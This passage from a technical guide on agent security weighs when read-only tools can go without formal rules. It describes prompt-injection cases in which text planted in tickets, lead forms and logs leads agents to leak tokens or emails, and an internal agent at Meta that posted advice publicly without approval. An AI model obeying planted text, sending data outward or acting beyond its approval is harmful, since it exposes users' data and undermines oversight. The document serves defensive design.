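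Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages reduced the rate of successful leaks from 100% to 67% in one configuration. A list of permitted sites, enforced in code, reduced it to zero. Such a list can still fail in practice, because a trusted site may redirect the request to an untrusted one. OpenAI also found that strict lists cause many false alarms, which can get people used to clicking through warnings.

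OpenAI instead checks the exact web address. The agent may open an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found it on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning. A narrow leak probably remains, because the agent's choice among public pages can reveal information, as it did with Claude's web-fetching tool.

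Search queries need the same care because they also go to an outside company. OpenAI applies its check to searches in Deep Research as well as page visits. Many other products ask for permission only once per tool. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that a user who approves "web search" approves every later address and query without seeing them.

An external read therefore needs a rule even if all the other tools are exempt. When the rule blocks too much, a second model can review the blocked calls. In Shavit's tests, GPT-5.2 did this without seeing any tool output. It allowed 23 of the 73 legitimate calls, many of them web fetches and chat lookups, and 1 of the 238 malicious ones. The malicious call it allowed was an email search, and the audit would still have flagged any step that sent something. Shavit didn't test attacks designed to fool the reviewer.

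### Internal records that outsiders write

The database company Supabase offers agents a read-only mode that blocks every query that would change data. But its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection "the number one concern" even in that mode, because text stored in the database can contain instructions for the agent to retrieve personal information.

The post responds to a demonstration by the security company General Analysis, which Willison (2025) summarises. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. In one of them, a customer has written instructions for the agent to copy secret access tokens from another table into the ticket, where the customer can read them. Nothing prevents this, because the agent's database account has access to every row.

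Read-only mode would have blocked the copying. If the agent had no other way to send data, the tokens would have reached only the developer's screen. In that case, the mode protects more than Supabase's warning suggests, but coding agents usually have another way to send data, such as a terminal. Supabase says it knows of no customer who has lost data this way, and it advises developers to connect agents only to databases containing test data.

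Logs and other records that aren't messages can also contain planted text. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, recommends read-only tools as the default but treats logs and measurements as untrusted input. A log of failed logins, for instance, may contain whatever an attacker typed as a username.

Salesforce had a similar problem with sales leads. Its customers can put a form on their websites, and whatever a visitor types becomes a record in the customer's internal database. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that researchers at Noma Security submitted a lead with instructions in it. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the lead, the agent collected email addresses from the database and sent them out in a web request.

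Salesforce had also let one of its trusted domains expire. An attacker could have registered it and received the data with little chance of anyone noticing. A developer who reviewed this agent on paper might have wrongly classed the record as internal and the destination as trusted. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted domains.

### Records the user may not see

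A read-only tool can do harm even without an attacker. If it can return records that the user has no right to see, an ordinary question may be enough to expose them, as happened when Ma et al.'s specialist agents disclosed restricted details about coworkers.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) separates which tools a role may use from which records it may see. For example, the manager of Store A may use the ticket search, which can search every store's tickets but returns only Store A's. The filter runs when the tool queries the data, so the model never receives the other records and can't reveal them.

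Many companies' databases already have rules like these. An agent without its own specification still depends on them, and it loses their protection if it connects through a shared account with wider access, which was the weakness in the Supabase demonstration.

People other than the person who asked may also see the answer. Suppose an HR manager uses a shared chat channel to ask an agent for someone's salary. The manager is entitled to the figure, but the other people in the channel aren't. A private reply would solve this. Otherwise, the agent should have access only to information that everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

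### When someone acts on the answer

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer on the forum without approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it. The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, employees had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta says nobody mishandled user data.

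A Meta spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", but the forum post was an action. A rule requiring approval for posts would have kept the advice from going further than the engineer, though it couldn't have made the advice correct. If the engineer had read the same answer privately and followed it, the result might have been the same, and no check on tool calls would have prevented it.

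An outsider can cause the same kind of error deliberately. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an agent searches the user's mail for a password-reset link and finds two possible emails, one from an AOL address. The agent opens an email's text without asking the user to endorse it, because it only needs to display a link. The agent does nothing consequential, but a user who clicks a fraudulent link could lose the account. A developer could reduce the risk by displaying the sender's address with the link or showing only links to the company's real site.

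When another agent or a program acts on the answer, such as software that rejects candidates by their CV scores, nobody has a chance to notice that the answer looks odd. The AIOps survey describes a system called STRATUS, which separates the agents that only read from one that makes repairs and can undo them. This division is sensible, but if a read-only agent bases its diagnosis on a log with planted text, the repair agent may act on that diagnosis. The hand-off therefore needs a rule, even though the lookups can be exempt.

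### Conditions for an exemption

These cases suggest four conditions for leaving out a specification altogether:

| Condition | What can happen without it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted authorship:** only people the operator trusts can write or alter the data. | A stranger's text misleads the agent or its reader. | Web forms, imports, comments, logs and saved memory |
| **No outward channel:** neither the lookup nor the display of the answer contacts an outside party. | Private data leaves in a web address, a search query or a link to an image. | Network traffic, and how the application displays links and images |
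| **The user's own access rights:** everyone who sees the answer may see every record the tool can return. | An employee learns a colleague's salary. | The account the agent uses, and where its answers appear |
| **Nothing consequential downstream:** no other tool, program or agent can take a consequential action because of the result. | Planted text or a mistake leads to a payment or a deletion. | The agent's other tools, and everything that receives its output |

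The handbook agent meets all four conditions, and so does an agent that looks up opening hours in a company's own database and shows them to whoever asks. Microsoft's advice on when plain tool-calling is enough describes a similar agent, with one trusted source and one trusted destination.

Trusted authorship is the easiest condition for a developer to relax. If the other three hold, an attacker who completely fools the model still can't steal data or change anything, and the remaining danger is a wrong answer. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public restaurant reviews, but not for one that gives engineers maintenance instructions. Trusted authorship can't replace the other three, because an agent can disclose or delete something by mistake even when nobody has planted text, as the calendar agent did with the medical appointment.

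Most agents will fail the condition about consequential actions because they have at least one tool that writes or sends. A developer can still exempt the local reads, as Shavit did, and keep the checks on everything else. Whether the agent must then track what it has read depends on how those checks work. Shavit's code compares each call with a plan written in advance, so planted text can't add to the plan. In a system that uses integrity labels, an exempt read must still label its result, or a later check will treat untrusted text as trusted.

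### What to record anyway

An exempt tool still needs a log, because the conditions for its exemption may be false. In February 2026, the security company Mitiga published a skill that looked like a testing tool but read a developer's entire codebase and sent it to an outside server. Li and colleagues, in their analysis of Agent Skills, report that the audit log was empty afterwards. They add that recording an agent's actions isn't enough when the agent does exactly what someone asked, because the harm lies in what it read and where the data went. To recognise that harm, a developer needs a description of which files and connections to expect.

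For the handbook agent, a useful record would contain:

- who asked, and who could see the answer
- each tool call with its full arguments
- the identifiers and number of the records returned
- every network request by the agent or its tools, including requests that failed

The log should hold identifiers, not the records themselves, or it becomes another store of private data to protect. It should also keep full web addresses, because the shortened versions that many interfaces show can leave out the part that contains stolen data.

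Individual log entries may look harmless. When Lan and colleagues' attacker split a secret across several requests, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26% of runs, compared with 97% when the attacker sent it whole. Reviewers therefore have to look at a session's requests together.

The number of records matters for a similar reason. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agents' saved memory, logs every read and limits each one to 1,000 entries, so copying a larger store takes more than one logged read. The log shows the theft only afterwards, and a caller with the right identity can still copy everything. A limit on reads per hour would slow the copying and is simple enough to add without a full specification.

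### Changes that should reopen the decision

An exemption describes a deployment at one moment. For the handbook agent, any of these changes should lead to a new review:

- A developer adds a tool that writes, sends or fetches, such as one that submits leave requests.
- The personnel department lets staff comment on handbook pages, or imports pages from an insurer's website.
- The agent starts to save notes between sessions, or gets an account with wider access.
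- Its answers appear in a shared channel or become available to customers.
- Another agent or program starts to use its answers.
- Something the exemption relied on changes without anyone touching the agent, such as a trusted domain that expires or a new release of the search tool.

Code can catch a change in the agent's tools, as with the airline's weather service, but it can't easily detect that the personnel department has opened the handbook to comments. The department may not know that an agent reads the handbook. Someone has to be responsible for the exemption and check the sources regularly.

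The four conditions hold even if the airline switches to a model that is worse at resisting attacks, because none of them depends on that resistance. The airline should still test a new model's answers before staff rely on them.

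## What do standards and official guidance require?

The airline decided that its handbook agent didn't need a specification, but an auditor or regulator might disagree, so the airline also has to know what outside bodies expect. As of December 2026, most of what they have published is voluntary guidance. The EU's AI Act is a law, but its cybersecurity duty covers only certain uses of AI. The US standards body has planned security controls for agents but hasn't yet published a draft.

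### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but a planted instruction seems to fit that last description.

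The duty depends on what a system is for, not on what it can read or do. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so it covers a model that scores job applicants even if the model has no tools. It may not cover an agent that reads strangers' email and can send email itself. Some listed systems are exempt because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. Read-only access does not qualify a system for this exemption, which never applies to systems that profile people.

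Providers must describe their cybersecurity measures in the system's technical documentation, but they choose the measures themselves. The article does not require machine-checkable rules or a proof.

The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers should check the Act's current consolidated text for the date.

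### NIST's overlays and agent projects

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. (An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".)

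According to Digital Health Insights, the single-agent case covers tools such as coding assistants that can act on their own within a company, and the multi-agent case covers several agents that coordinate on a complex job. The number of agents alone is a poor guide to risk, but NIST may still address differences in authority when it writes the overlays.

In January, NIST (2026) planned to publish the volume on agents last and finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. It intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but the project page, updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the January outline, so the volume on agents may also be late.

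The outline covers predictive AI, such as models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. Its proposed controls include tagging personal data and accepting input only from trusted sources in approved formats. An agent developer could use both now. NIST assumes the systems have moderate impact, so the outline has no lighter version for low-risk ones. Organisations would apply the overlay "on an as-needed basis".

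NIST's work on agent identity is further along. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks, among other things, how agents differ from other software and which standards need to change. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the project covers agents that use tools to take actions, but not systems that only retrieve documents to inform an answer or only run a language model. Leaving those systems out of scope doesn't mean that NIST considers them safe.

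The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles based partly on them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity, and that its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should also be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST recommends combining this separation with controlled delegation, least privilege and deterministic access decisions to stop a confused deputy. A deterministic decision needs a rule that a program can evaluate, so NIST is close to recommending a machine-checkable policy.

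Organisations are meant to apply the ten principles according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its surroundings, and the data and tools it can use. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples.

NIST also began a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, its priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. These are plans for future work and set no requirements for developers.

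### OWASP on excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, gives more concrete instructions in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers LLM systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. The advice applies to any LLM system that can call tools, whatever causes the model to go wrong.

In one example, a personal assistant agent only has to summarise a user's email, but its mail plugin can also send messages. A malicious email gets the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A plugin that could only read mail would prevent this. Limiting how fast the plugin can send messages would only reduce the damage.

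Removing write access isn't always enough. OWASP also describes a tool that reads one user's documents through a privileged account that can access everyone's files. OWASP recommends running each tool with the current user's permissions, which is also one of the conditions for exempting the handbook agent.

OWASP recommends complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, in which the systems that receive an agent's requests check every one against security policies. The decision to allow a request therefore doesn't depend on the LLM. OWASP doesn't prescribe a format for the policies, but checking every request is practical only if a program can do it.

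OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, lists risks specific to agents, including poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard, a checklist for software in general, and refers developers of LLM systems to it mainly for input handling. The standard has three levels, so a low-risk application can aim for a level with fewer requirements. Both documents are voluntary unless a contract or customer requires them.

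### National cybersecurity agencies

The fullest official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The US agency CISA, one of the five, announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the airline's support agent, which handles customer records and refunds. But much of the document is about controlling agents with that kind of access, and its conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, so many organisations will probably read the limit as advice on where to start.

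All four of the conditions that can create a need for a specification appear in the guidance. The table pairs the agencies' examples with limits they recommend elsewhere in the document:

| Condition | Example | Recommended limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | A phishing email persuades an agent that monitors mail to download malware | Filter inputs and consider how far to trust each source |
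| User input | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs | Set explicit "do-not-do" rules and have a person review any deletion of logs |
| Third-party tools | An attacker takes over a scheduling tool and exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up | Approve specific tools and versions, and check authorisation at each request |
| Hand-offs | Other agents trust a procurement agent whose access an attacker has gained | Set strict boundaries between agents, and give delegated authority an expiry time and a recorded origin |

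The agencies also recommend "declarative safety contracts" with constraints that agents can't override, but they don't define the term or specify a format. A system prompt alone wouldn't qualify. Because the agencies also advise checking each request at a central policy decision point, they are in effect recommending machine-checkable rules. They don't call for a proof that the rules are right, but they do recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that Doshi and colleagues adapted to work out the calendar agent's rules.

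Some of the other recommendations are weaker, such as having a second agent check new tasks against policy or letting several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. If those agents read the same poisoned document, one attack could get them all to approve an action. For high-stakes actions, the agencies add human approval, and they want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when it is needed.

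*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends deterministic safeguards outside the LLM, especially when a system calls tools or APIs. To judge the possible damage, a developer should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This test is useful for the airline because an attacker could do much more damage with a refund tool than with a weather lookup.

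Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports another NCSC principle, that an LLM should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it. The effect of this principle depends on who counts as a party. It would have stopped the ServiceNow attack only if the parties included both the administrator and the author of the malicious ticket.

On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC had already warned in May that agents may act faster than people can review their actions, as the magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. An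 approval step therefore has to make the agent wait until a person has reviewed the action.

### Industry guidance

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026 as a preliminary overview. The brief advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits on tools and actions that text in the model's context can't override. It discusses a ban on combining all three parts of the lethal trifecta only as a possible measure for higher-risk uses, because the ban can make agents less useful.

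The brief cites CaMeL as a design with deterministic guarantees but doesn't discuss how much legitimate work such designs can prevent. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a general trade-off between security and usefulness, and suggests combining fixed limits with classifiers that flag likely attacks. It treats permissions that expand and shrink during a task as an open research question, although systems like Progent already offer a version of them.

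Guidance from September 2026 by staff at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, is firmer. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports two rules from it that a program can enforce:

- **Default denial:** A policy engine evaluates each tool call and blocks any call that no rule allows. The guidance considers this the most important design pattern for agent security, and names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to implement it.
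- **Scoped retrieval:** The system limits each query to the user's own permissions and filters the results before the model sees them. If a person can't open a record in the ordinary application, their agent can't either.

Scoped retrieval is the more important rule for read-only tools. It would have protected the restricted records in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

Under the same guidance, low-impact actions can run without approval if confidence in them is high, while high-impact actions go to a person regardless of confidence. A confidence score supplied by the model is a weak safeguard because an attacker may be able to influence it, but the risk is limited because the action must also be low-impact and pass the policy engine. Default denial also works from an agent's first day, whereas the guidance calls for at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour.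 AWS created Cedar, so it has an interest in this approach, but evidence from systems like Progent and Soteria also supports it.

Google's *Focus on Agents* sets a much lower threshold for human approval, covering any action that alters a user's data or is done on the user's behalf. A coding agent that followed this rule would ask for approval constantly, and people refuse fewer dangerous requests as the number of prompts grows. Google's advice on permissions is more practical. It treats least privilege as an upper limit and recommends narrowing access further for each request, so that an agent filling in a form shares only the details the form needs.

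### Where the texts agree and differ

| Text | Status | What it applies to | Form of the limits | Low-risk or read-only agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Law, with a proposed postponement | Listed uses, whatever the agent can access | The provider chooses and documents them | Some narrow tasks are exempt |
| NIST's agent overlays | Planned | Single agents and multi-agent systems | Not yet published | Not yet published |
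| NIST's identity principles | Advice | Agents that act through tools | Deterministic access decisions | Effort depends on risk |
| OWASP on excessive agency | Advice | Any LLM system that calls tools | Policy check on every request | Reads still need the user's own permissions |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Advice | Any agent | Constraints the agent can't override | The only recommended use is low-risk |
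| Frontier Model Forum | Advice | Any agent, with a stricter option for higher risk | Limits outside the model's reasoning | The trifecta ban may be unnecessary |
| SANS and AWS | Advice | Every tool call | Rules in a policy engine | Low-impact actions can skip approval |

All the detailed guidance on agents recommends narrow permissions and limits that the model can't waive. Most of it also recommends human approval for actions with serious effects. The sources differ mainly on which agents need these controls. OWASP and the national agencies decide this by the agent's access to tools, which covers nearly every agent, while Article 15 goes by the system's purpose. None of the texts exempts an agent simply because it is read-only, and none offers a test as specific as Microsoft's criteria or Meta's Rule of Two.

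None of the agent guidance in the table requires a formal specification by name. The closest match is a control called "Formal Correspondence", which NIST's January outline proposes for predictive AI. In SP 800-53, this control calls for the developer to produce a formal (strictly mathematical) top-level specification and, as far as feasible, a proof that it is consistent with a formal model of the security policy. The outline is a discussion draft, so NIST could still drop items. NIST may also have selected controls broadly, since the same list includes automatic voltage regulation for power equipment.

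A company that follows the SANS and AWS guidance needs a formal specification, whether or not it uses the term, in the looser sense that a program only has to decide whether an action complies. The company's policy engine denies calls by default, so it needs machine-checkable rules for the calls it allows.
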